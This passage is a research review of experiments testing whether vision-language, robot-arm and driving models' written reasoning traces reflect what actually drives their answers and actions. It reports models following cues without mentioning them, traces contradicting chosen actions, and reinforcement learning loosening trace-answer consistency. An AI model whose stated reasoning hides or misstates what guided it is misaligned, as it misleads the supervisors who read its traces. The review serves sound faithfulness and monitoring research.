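On the polygons, two of the other three models also made more errors but fewer silent ones, while Gemma3 made more of both. On photographs with recoloured objects, adding the hint increased both in all four models. Results varied just as much in small runs on closed models. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues without mentioning them in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue each time. Asking Qwen2.5-VL to state its evidence and acknowledge any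 cues eliminated its remaining silent failures on 40 polygon scenes, but it still gave the wrong answer in 39 of them, as before. A line such as "a sign says to turn left" in a robot's reasoning trace is therefore no evidence that the robot will distrust the sign.

### Corrupting what the model looks at

In the cue test, researchers change the input but don't edit the trace. They can also corrupt part of the trace and see whether the answer changes, which tests more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied this second test to DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can zoom in on part of an image while reasoning, so their traces alternate between text and cropped images. On V\* Bench, where the questions concern small objects in large pictures, the models answered 89% and 87% of questions correctly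 when they used the zoom.

Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with a crop from the wrong part of the picture. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. Replacing the crops with random noise or masking the relevant object changed accuracy by about one point or less. When they left the crops alone and inserted a mistake into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The answers mostly did not depend on the crops, even though the traces read as if the model had zoomed in and found its answer there.

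One reason corrupting the crops had little effect is that the full image stays in the model's context, so the model can answer without using the crop. Another is that many of the crops were useless. Human annotators found that the crops supported the answer in only 54% of DeepEyes's traces and 37% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Swapping one irrelevant crop for another should change little, so the result does not show that a good crop would not affect these models' answers. Liu and colleagues trained a third model with an added reward for crops that were small but sufficient to answer the question. Its crops were relevant more often (70%), and corrupting them lowered its score by 3.7 points. That drop was significant but much smaller than the 17.8 points it lost when they corrupted its text.

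The comparison between text and image also favours the text. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to introduce mistakes by changing the reasoning to support one of the wrong options. The corrupted text therefore suggested a specific wrong answer, whereas a misplaced crop mostly just removed evidence.

An experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and gave Qwen2.5-VL different texts to continue from:

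| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning, written with the misleading cues present | 3 |
| The model's reasoning from the same scene without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from that uncued reasoning | 38 |
| The uncued reasoning with its answer edited out | 1 |

The supplied text had a large effect, but stating the answer alone was enough to produce it. Giving the reasons without the answer did not help, although the text left after editing was mostly generic, and more informative reasoning might have helped. An experiment that rewrites a whole trace, including its conclusion, can therefore find that the model depends strongly on the trace even if it ignores the scene description and the justification.

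### Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy and loosen the trace

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open models, all made by applying reinforcement learning to the same VLM. They gave the models either a false caption or a false opening to their own reasoning. Both lowered accuracy substantially. Adding "but I think" after the false opening recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the models could often still answer correctly.

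Some models kept much of their accuracy despite the false opening, but their traces often supported one option while they answered with another. The most robust models were also the least consistent, even on questions with no false text. Other models followed the false reasoning to a false answer, so their traces and answers remained consistent. This is the trade-off described earlier between limiting the harm from a false trace and keeping the trace informative.

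Zhao and colleagues call this consistency "faithfulness" and state that they mean only whether the final answer matches the trace's conclusion. It is the still-image counterpart of trace-action agreement, and it does not establish dependence either.

They then trained a model to see where the inconsistency came from. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for the format alone and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the reasoning supported the answer. As training went on, accuracy rose and the traces increasingly disagreed with the answers. Mixing true and false captions and reasoning into the training data made the model more robust to false captions but did not stop the disagreement from growing. Rewarding agreement between trace and answer restored it, but combining that reward with the mixed data made training unstable. This finding does not contradict that of Balasubramanian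 and colleagues, whose models mentioned cues more often after reinforcement learning, because a trace can mention a cue and still end in a different answer from the one the model gives.

o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closed models tested, all lost less accuracy than the open models and contradicted their own reasoning less often. They still made similar mistakes. In one trace, the model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. The comparison with open models is more direct for false captions than for false openings, because the researchers could not write directly into a closed model's reasoning and had to tell it in the prompt to begin with the false text. Even so, the results suggest that the open models' inconsistency comes from how developers trained them and could be avoided.

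### Does leaving out a cue make a trace unfaithful?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who offers a trace as an explanation to verify it and report the result. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of that paper. They object that much of the evidence against traces comes from cue tests, which count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so a missing cue may only mean the trace is a summary.

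Their experiments used text-only models and questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". In three small models, at least 80% of the traces behind answers that had switched to the hinted option did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then measured whether the hint had worked through those traces anyway. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint, cₕ the trace written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. They compared two averages:

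Direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question and keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the trace that the hint produced. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The hint had changed the reasoning, and the changed reasoning made the hinted answer more likely even though the hint appeared nowhere in the text. The answer therefore depended on the trace, by the definition of dependence used here.

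They also sampled many traces for each question, reasoning that if one summary omitted the hint, another should include it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it reached almost 90% in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. With hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, more samples made little difference in any of the three models. But a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, mentioned these hints more often with more samples.

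The objection shows that an unmentioned cue does not prove the trace irrelevant. It is much less reassuring to someone who reads a trace to find out why the model acted. If a hint pushes the reasoning towards a wrong answer and the trace gives other grounds for that answer, the trace is misleading even if every word of it affected the outcome. A supervisor also usually sees one trace, not sixteen. The hints that stayed hidden, the metadata and the squares, seem more like a thick bounding box than a professor's opinion does, so the text-only results give little reason to expect that traces would mention image cues with more sampling.

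The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because the model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. Balasubramanian and colleagues prefer the cue test to edited traces because edited text is unlike anything the model would write. They add that some hidden factor may produce both the trace and the answer, which neither kind of test fully rules out.

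### From one picture to an agent

Embodied agents use VLMs of the same kind, so they probably also give false descriptions and are strongly influenced by text in the context. A false caption resembles a wrong answer from the camera agent's vision tool, and a false opening resembles a mistaken plan from an earlier step. Researchers can also use the cue test on embodied agents if they change the scene instead of adding a hint, for example by removing an object from driving footage.

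In these tests, the model answers a single question without getting a second look. The tests therefore help estimate e from the earlier calculation, the rate at which false beliefs arise, but not r, the rate at which later observations correct them. They also leave out the effects of an agent's memory and its own movements.

The output also differs. A VLM answers by writing a letter or a word, using the same process that wrote the trace, and it may repeat an answer already stated there. A robot arm system has to turn the words into motion, often through a separate component, so the strong effect of text on answers may not extend to movement. To find out, researchers have to change the words and watch what the arm does.

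## Experiments that rewrite or remove a robot arm's reasoning

In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues used a person's feedback to rewrite a robot arm's written reasoning, then let the arm act on the new text. According to Trinh and colleagues, one rewrite per attempt raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

The arm received the advice as text, so its motion must have depended on that text to some degree. The experiment is weaker evidence about the traces the model writes unaided. The person could see the right answer and was helping with tasks where the model usually failed, so the new text probably contained information the model had not worked out for itself. A trace that repeats what the model has already extracted from the image might have much less effect on the motion.

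### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh and colleagues used a program with a fixed rule, instead of a person, to alter the text. The program searches for 29 object names used in LIBERO and replaces each one it finds with another from the list, usually one that makes no sense in context. For example, "turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box". The program can alter both instructions and reasoning traces, so the researchers could make the two disagree about the object.

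They applied it to DeepThinkVLA, the model that controlled the arm at the stove, on ten tasks called LIBERO-Goal. All ten take place in one scene with the same objects, including a stove, a bowl and a wine bottle, so the model can identify the task, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate, only from language. The researchers ran 600 episodes (attempts at a task) under each of four conditions and counted an episode as a success only if the arm completed the original task.

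| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | The same, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | The correct trace, supplied by the researchers | 59.3% |

The researchers intervened every time the model wrote a new trace. To supply a correct trace, they ran the model twice. The first run received the current image and the correct instruction, and they kept its trace but discarded its actions. The second run received the same image, the swapped instruction and the saved trace, and the arm carried out its actions.

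The last two rows of the table give the most direct test of dependence. Both use the same wrong instruction and the same starting states. Supplying a correct trace raised success by 47.8 points. That trace was the only input that still contained the original goal, so it did more than restate what the model had already got from the image.

The researchers' edit caused the difference between the two conditions, so a single misperception behind both the words and the movement cannot explain the result either.

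Success increased on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 points. If the trace had no effect, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance of all ten improving would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. Because the correct trace replaced a wrong one, some of the gain may come from removing misleading text. Trinh and colleagues point out that pairing the swapped instruction with an empty trace would separate the effect of removing the wrong trace from that of adding the correct one.

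### A prediction that failed

Before supplying any correct traces, Trinh and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis that the arm takes its target from the trace and not from the instruction. If so, a correct trace should repair nearly all the damage done by a swapped instruction, and they predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below the clean runs. It ended up 38.0 points below, which refuted the hypothesis by their own rules. The correct trace improved success on all ten tasks, but it recovered only a little over half of the 85.8 points lost when the instruction was swapped.

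The instruction probably accounts for much of the shortfall. The model reads it again when it produces the motion, so a wrong instruction, like an image, can affect the motion directly even when the trace is correct. Correcting only the trace should therefore leave many failures, and in this experiment the arm still failed in about four episodes out of ten.

But some of the 38 points may also come from giving the model two contradictory texts, a combination that was rare or absent in its training. The program duplicated the markers that open and close a trace, because the saved text already contained them. Trinh and colleagues checked the effect at one moment of one task by feeding the model its own unchanged trace. The first action shifted by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. They did not measure the effect on success over a whole episode. The doubled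 markers contain no instruction to go to the stove, so they do not explain the direction of the result, but they could have changed its size.

Swapping names only in the trace lowered performance by 20.8 points, and swapping them only in the instruction lowered it by 38.0, nearly twice as much. Trinh and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, because they had calculated beforehand that ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected. The trace also received new random names in each episode, while the instruction kept the same ones throughout a run, so the larger drop may not mean that the instruction matters more.

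These results come from one model in simulation, and other models can differ greatly in how much they follow the reasoning trace rather than the instruction. Trinh and colleagues cite *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which another model, GraspVLA, received traces that did not match its instructions. It completed the task in the trace in 94% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

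### When the image settles the task

Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped names in the trace across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, while leaving the instruction correct. The swaps lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal (20.8 when they repeated the experiment after rebuilding their software), but by only 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object.

They attribute the gap to differences in what the arm needs language for. On LIBERO-Goal, language alone determines the goal. On LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to take. On LIBERO-Object, it always puts something in a basket. LIBERO-Long has more varied goals, but eight of its nine scenes are used for only one task each, so a trained model can largely recognise the task from the scene. A wrong name in the trace then has less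 effect, because the image already indicates the right action.

Yin and colleagues, who built the model, found a similar pattern when they replaced its traces with random ones. Success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 96.8% to 60.2%, while success on the other three task groups fell by one to six points. The explanation is more convincing because both experiments show this pattern, but it still rests on comparing four groups that differ in other ways. Trinh and colleagues had planned a finer test across all forty tasks, based on how many similar objects each scene contained, but they dropped it because that number was constant within three of the four groups.

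The image may also limit the effect of a false trace on LIBERO-Goal itself. Trinh and colleagues examined five episodes of the stove task with swapped traces. The arm succeeded in the three where the trace named something absent from the scene, such as a basket or milk. It failed in the two where the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and in both it acted on the cream cheese. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, confusing two objects that are both present would be more dangerous than inventing one, because an invented object gives the arm nothing to reach for.

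### Removing a trace does less harm than falsifying it

Yin and colleagues also removed the trace. Average success across the four groups fell only from 96.8% to 96.5%, and even on LIBERO-Goal it was still 96.0%. The model can evidently do these tasks from the image and instruction alone. But a random trace disrupted its actions, so it does not ignore the trace when there is one.

Deleting a trace therefore shows only whether the model needs it. A model that does well without a trace may still depend on one when it is present, which falsifying the trace can reveal. For an arm like this one, a false trace can cause failures that would not have happened without it, even though a true trace adds little to success on familiar tasks.

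Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing tasks, made the reasoning trace matter more. When they changed how the simulated arm's joints could move, the success rate of the model trained this way fell by 24.4 points with the trace and 27.7 without it. A version trained only on demonstrations also wrote traces but lost 32.0 points, about as much as a baseline model without reasoning (31.6). The trace seems to have helped the model trained with reinforcement learning cope with the change, but the 3.3-point difference is small and does not show that the arm did what the text said.

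*When Reasoning Helps Action* tested that directly on the version trained with reinforcement learning. It ran the same 100 episodes with eight kinds of reasoning trace on LIBERO-Plus, which adds unfamiliar textures, lighting and distracting objects. Some edits reversed one type of claim and left the rest of the text unchanged, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding".

| Trace given to the model | Success | Share of edited traces after which the gripper command changed |
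|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong spatial claims | 88% | 24.2% |
| Opposite action | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The paper takes the changed gripper commands as evidence that the actions depend on the reasoning. The changes do show that the arm was sensitive to having different text in its context, but it is doubtful that the meaning of the text mattered, as the stricter definition of dependence requires. Replacing "grasp" with "release" changed the gripper command about as often as deleting the trace did, and less often than gibberish did. The replacement also changed the distance the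 gripper moved towards its target by only 0.1 millimetres on average.

This is hard to reconcile with the name-swap results, since both experiments used versions of the same model. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference, because the large effect appeared only on LIBERO-Goal. But the average loss across Trinh and colleagues' four groups is about eight points, which is outside the interval for wrong objects on LIBERO-Plus (a five-point loss to a seven-point gain). The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues changed every object name in every trace, while the LIBERO-Plus experiment left a trace unchanged if it contained no claim of the relevant type.

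The experiments suggest that this model uses its trace mainly to decide which object to act on, and mostly when the scene doesn't make the choice clear. Correcting a statement about whether the gripper is holding something would probably not change what the arm does. This result is specific to this model and its training, since correcting a driving model's traces in the same paper did change how it braked.

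### Forcing an action before the trace is finished

Another way to measure dependence is to interrupt the model while it is writing. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with a model of the kind Zawalski and colleagues introduced, which writes the parts of its trace in a fixed order. They forced it to produce an action after each part and compared that action with the one it chose after the complete trace:

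AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Aᵢ is the action after the first i parts, and A is the action after all of them. The score, which Duan and colleagues call "action faithfulness", is the sum of the absolute differences between their components. A large score means that the remaining parts change the action considerably, while a score close to zero means that the action was in effect already fixed after the first i parts.

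Over 1,000 steps of LIBERO tasks, the score was notably low when the model wrote nothing, so the arm's actions were fairly close to those it would have taken after writing a full trace. Duan and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA, the robot model they started from, which had learned to act without reasoning. Further training on traces apparently preserved its ability to act directly from images.

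Stopping the trace partway changed the action more than skipping it entirely. This result is more puzzling, because skipping all of the text should change the action most if the action were built up gradually from it. One possible reason is that Duan and colleagues always trained the model on complete traces, so a partial trace was an unfamiliar input that could disturb the action regardless of its content. A high score may then reflect this disturbance as well as the action's dependence on the text.

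A low score is ambiguous too, because the measure shortens the trace but never makes it false. Yin and colleagues' model would probably score low, since it worked well with no trace, yet random text badly degraded its performance. The score also treats all differences in movement alike. A small error repeated at every step can make the gripper miss a cup, while a large difference in one movement may not matter if the arm corrects it at the next step.

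Duan and colleagues developed the measure to check a faster way of writing traces, in which the model writes all the parts at once and bases each on the text from the previous step. Average success on LIBERO was 80.0%, against 70.3% for the ordinary method, and on a real arm the two were about equal (63.3% and 64.0%). Slightly outdated text evidently did little harm, but this is weak evidence that the text doesn't affect what the arm does, because the old text usually still applied. In recordings of a real robot, only 8.4% of the plan's wording changed from one step to the next. A version that acted on even older text had 75% success instead of 83% on LIBERO-Object, where the layout of the objects varies, though with 100 trials each, the difference could be chance.

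### Learning from traces without writing them

If an arm can act almost as well without its trace, it is unclear why training on traces improves performance. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three explanations in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. Learning to write about objects and plans might improve what the network extracts from an image. Traces might make learning easier by dividing the process of getting from image to motion into smaller steps. Or the extra text might simply give the network more computation before it acts.

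They trained models on the same demonstrations in different ways and compared how well the models acted. One model first learned to write traces, then learned to act without them. Another learned to write a trace before acting, but some of its training examples left the trace out, a method called *reasoning dropout*. Neither model wrote a trace during the tests below.

| Training | Writes a trace when acting | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
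|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Traces first, then actions | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full traces throughout | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, each model attempted 13,500 episodes across 90 LIBERO tasks in three versions, two of which moved objects from their usual positions. Traces raised success on these tasks by 9.2 points, and the dropout model kept 9.0 of those points without generating any text. Its gain must therefore have come from what the network learned during training. The traces were functional in the sense of Foutter and colleagues, but the improvement is not evidence that they were faithful.

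The results for DeepThinkVLA fit this account. Yin and colleagues trained one version on demonstrations without traces, and it reached 92.7% on LIBERO. The version trained with traces reached 96.5% when they removed its trace and 96.8% when it wrote one. Training with traces therefore accounted for nearly all of the 4.1-point gain.

The benefit of reasoning traces does not seem to come from extra computation. Chen and colleagues gave some models up to 300 meaningless tokens in place of a trace, and these models scored 63% to 64%, slightly below the model trained only on actions. Showing the model traces during training without teaching it to write them helped a little (70.3%). Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to produce traces improves how the network represents the scene, and that training it to draw on the traces when choosing actions helps it use that representation. They did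 not examine the networks' internals to confirm this.

On the real arm, models kept less of the benefit when they didn't write traces. With 111 trials per model, full traces added 27 points. Without writing, the model that learned traces first kept about 19 of those points, and the dropout model kept about 10. Chen and colleagues think the simulated tasks are so repetitive that a model can absorb their traces completely, while the real tasks included unfamiliar objects and positions. The dropout model typically failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting obstacles, which a written object location or a reason for moving higher might prevent. When the target was on a raised surface, the model that wrote traces succeeded 58% of the time and the dropout model 25%. For tasks that depended on left and right, which are common in the training data, writing made no clear difference.

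Writing a trace can therefore help at the moment of acting, most clearly in situations the model has not seen often. But the arm can succeed even when parts of the trace are false. Chen and colleagues show traces from successful episodes that contain wrong or invented features of the scene. These errors may not have affected the arm's actions, or the features may not have mattered for the task.

Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained one model to act immediately or write a reasoning trace first, depending on a marker in the input. A third setting makes it follow a person's instructions. They found that the settings performed similarly, so the model acts immediately by default, and they suggest switching on the trace when someone wants to read its plan. But similar success rates do not show that the model would choose the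 same action with and without the trace. It might go around an obstacle on the left when it writes a trace and on the right when it does not. The trace would then describe a movement that the arm would not have made without it.

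## Experiments that alter a driving model's reasoning or its camera images

A car's speed and recent positions largely determine where it will be a few seconds later. A driving model can therefore plan well from these numbers alone, without using its written reasoning or camera images. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a model many times with different inputs to measure how well it can plan this way.

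### Planning without a trace or a camera

Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 training examples, from recordings of real driving. Each example contains camera images, a reasoning trace, the path the human driver took, and a short text giving the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal. To produce the traces, they gave GPT-4.1 the annotated scene and the driver's future path, and told it to explain the driver's decision as if predicting it. The traces therefore explain movements that had already happened, as in the robot data of Zawalski and colleagues.

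The researchers trained versions of one seven-billion-parameter vision-language model and scored them in a simulation. The car followed the model's plans while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| What the model was trained with | Planning score at three seconds |
|---|---|
| Trace, images, all motion and navigation text | 92.4 |
| No trace | 92.6 |
| No trace and no images | 92.5 |
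| Trace and images, but no past positions | 87.9 |
| Trace and images, but no past positions or current motion | 81.3 |
| Trace and images, but no motion or navigation text | 79.2 |

A model that could not see the road scored as well as one that saw it and wrote out its reasoning. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, which holds that current training produces models whose plans follow the motion and navigation text, while the reasoning trace is a by-product that does not influence the plan. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate positions and speeds did not change the result, and the version with traces scored 91.7 afterwards.

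The table is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears, because each row describes a different network. A network trained without traces can reach the same score another way, so its success doesn't show whether the network trained with traces uses them. For example, the robot model of Yin and colleagues did almost as well without its trace, yet a random trace disrupted it. The blind model's equal score also suggests that the benchmark rarely requires vision. Song and colleagues similarly note that the motion text correlates strongly with the driver's path and that the surroundings change little.

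Manalu and colleagues object that comparing trained models doesn't test the effect of changing a trace's meaning while the model and scene stay fixed. The current version of the DriveMind paper includes one test that does. Song and colleagues replaced the final decision in the trace with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the same model continue to its plan. The average score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. But the plans could have changed without affecting the average much, since two different paths may score equally well. The rest of the trace also still described the original scene.

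Their most direct evidence comes from changing the motion text. They mirrored the car's past positions, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right, but did not change the images or the current motion. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every sample they inspected from the version trained with reinforcement learning, the reasoning trace still correctly supported the original direction. In another test, they added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by an average of 5.9 m, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car.

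These plans evidently followed the motion text even when the trace contradicted it. Song and colleagues also cite attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each earlier part of its input, but this evidence is less convincing. In the final layer, the planning step gave 27% of its attention to the motion and navigation text and 19% to the trace, but in the shallow and middle layers it gave more to the trace. Nineteen per cent is also not obviously a small share, and attention to a sentence does not establish whether its meaning affects the plan.

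### Editing the trace of a fixed model

Manalu and colleagues tested four existing driving models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, without retraining them. They let each model write its reasoning trace, edited the text and fed it back. The model then planned again from the same images and motion history, with the same random seed. The researchers made five edits.

| Edit | What it does | Example |
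|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the text | The model plans from an empty trace |
| Filler | Puts in meaningless tokens of the same length | Rows of full stops |
| Mistake | Has a language model rewrite the decision | Passing a stopped truck on the left becomes passing it on the right |
| Negate | Reverses the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the path is clear |
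| Swap | Inserts a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow the car ahead |

A separate language model labelled each decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and direction (left, straight or right), so that the last three edits changed the speed, the direction or both.

A model may react to any new wording, including wording that means the same thing. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had each trace paraphrased and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase, scene by scene:

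Δ(edit) = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the ADE between the trajectories planned from the altered text and the original text. If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.3 m and a reversed decision moves it by 0.9 m, the measured effect of the reversal is 0.6 m. The subtraction also removes any disturbance caused by feeding text back in, because the paraphrase is fed back in the same way.

To judge whether 0.6 m is a lot, they blanked the camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the average effects in metres on recordings from two datasets, DriveLM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

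| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

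Missing or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than text with the wrong meaning did. Averaged over both models, deletion and filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three changes of meaning had about 3%. Rewriting the decision affected ORION no more than paraphrasing did. The models seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, perhaps because an empty or garbled trace is an unfamiliar input, but they make little use of the text's meaning.

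Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning trace had almost no more effect than rewording it, but all three edits that changed the trace's meaning moved the path, by 14% to 19% as much as altering the camera images did. Yin and colleagues' robot arm behaved in much the same way.

Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the rewritten decision. Manalu and colleagues say that the newer model, Alpamayo-1.5, differs from it only in having also received reinforcement learning, which would make that training the likely reason for the different results. But *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Alpamayo-1.5 as also having a stronger VLM and more training data, which may also have contributed.

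Even with the paraphrase control, some of the effect of a swap could come from the amount of new wording, because a paraphrase keeps many of the original words and a sentence from another scene may keep none. This cannot explain the results for AutoVLA and ORION, where swaps had almost no effect. ADE also measures only how far a path moved, so it cannot show whether the car followed the new text or moved some other way.

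### Removing the object that the trace cites

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene rather than the text. They found the object cited as the reason in each trace, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view and frame in which it appeared. Then they had the model write a new trace and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo-1.5's traces, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

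Erasing a truck from an image can leave its shadow or the glow of its tail lights, which would still reveal the truck. The researchers therefore had five people rate three erasing tools, chose the one that also removed such traces, and discarded scenes where any remained.

None of the new traces cited the erased object. This is good evidence of grounding in one respect, since a model that wrote stock explanations from its motion history would sometimes have kept mentioning the truck. It doesn't show that the new explanations were true. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines that separately, using hand-labelled ratings of how reliable Alpamayo-1.5's traces are.

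The trajectory did not always follow the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and did not report how often this happened. Foutter and colleagues found similar mismatches when they inserted hazards into road scenes.

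Even a perfect match would not have shown dependence here, because the images changed along with the text.

### Stated directions and actual paths

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning trace and the planned path agreed in unedited outputs. They took the scenes where the trace specified going left or right and compared that direction with the side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
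|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its written reasoning, but changing the meaning of that reasoning had little effect on the path. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which can produce both the word "left" in the reasoning and a left turn.

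For Alpamayo-1.5, the model most sensitive to meaning, the stated direction predicted the side where the car ended up no better than chance. The test may be somewhat unfair to this model because its traces often describe small moves, such as a nudge around a parked truck. A car that nudges right can still end up on the left if it then returns to its lane or if the road bends left.

Speed may explain why edits to the trace moved Alpamayo-1.5's path even though the model's stated directions were so uninformative. Many of the edits changed whether the car should stop, slow down or accelerate, and ADE does not separate stopping short from steering aside. The model could depend on its text for speed but hardly at all for steering. Manalu and colleagues do not report speed and steering separately, but experiments on speed alone fit this explanation.

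### False warnings and nonsense in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scenario contained one relevant feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The researchers compared the speed change stated in the reasoning trace with the one the planner commanded.

ORION's text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian, and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking the lane. Much of this disagreement arose because Alpamayo-1.5 braked early and was soon crawling at a steady speed, while its trace still included instructions to slow down.

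They then replaced the traces with their own text while the car drove along an empty street. The table shows how the planned path changed, measured three seconds ahead for ORION and two seconds ahead for Alpamayo-1.5.

| Text put in place of the trace | ORION | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | 0.19 m longer | 0.35 m shorter |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | 0.17 m longer | 0.08 m longer |
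| Stop for a red light | 0.22 m longer | – |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | – | 0.39 m shorter |
| A trace ORION wrote at a step where it braked | 0.43 m shorter | – |
| The same trace with its words shuffled | 0.42 m shorter | – |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | 0.82 m shorter | – |

The driving model ORION planned to travel further when its written reasoning was to stop for a pedestrian. When it drove with that reasoning throughout, it averaged 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. The reasoning that made it brake described a clear road and a plan to keep speed, and the model still braked when those words were shuffled. Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times shortened the planned path by 3.7 metres, while repeating it three times lengthened the path slightly.

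ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through the text's meaning. This fits ORION's design, because the planner reads an embedding that can change with the text's length or vocabulary without encoding the text's advice. It also matches what Manalu and colleagues found when they tested ORION with different edits and real recordings.

The high agreement must therefore have another cause, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and motion respond separately to the same images. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, between 50% and 72% of ORION's traces mentioned something that was not there, compared with 17% to 19% for Alpamayo-1.5. A supervisor who checked only whether each model did what it wrote would still have rated ORION as more trustworthy.

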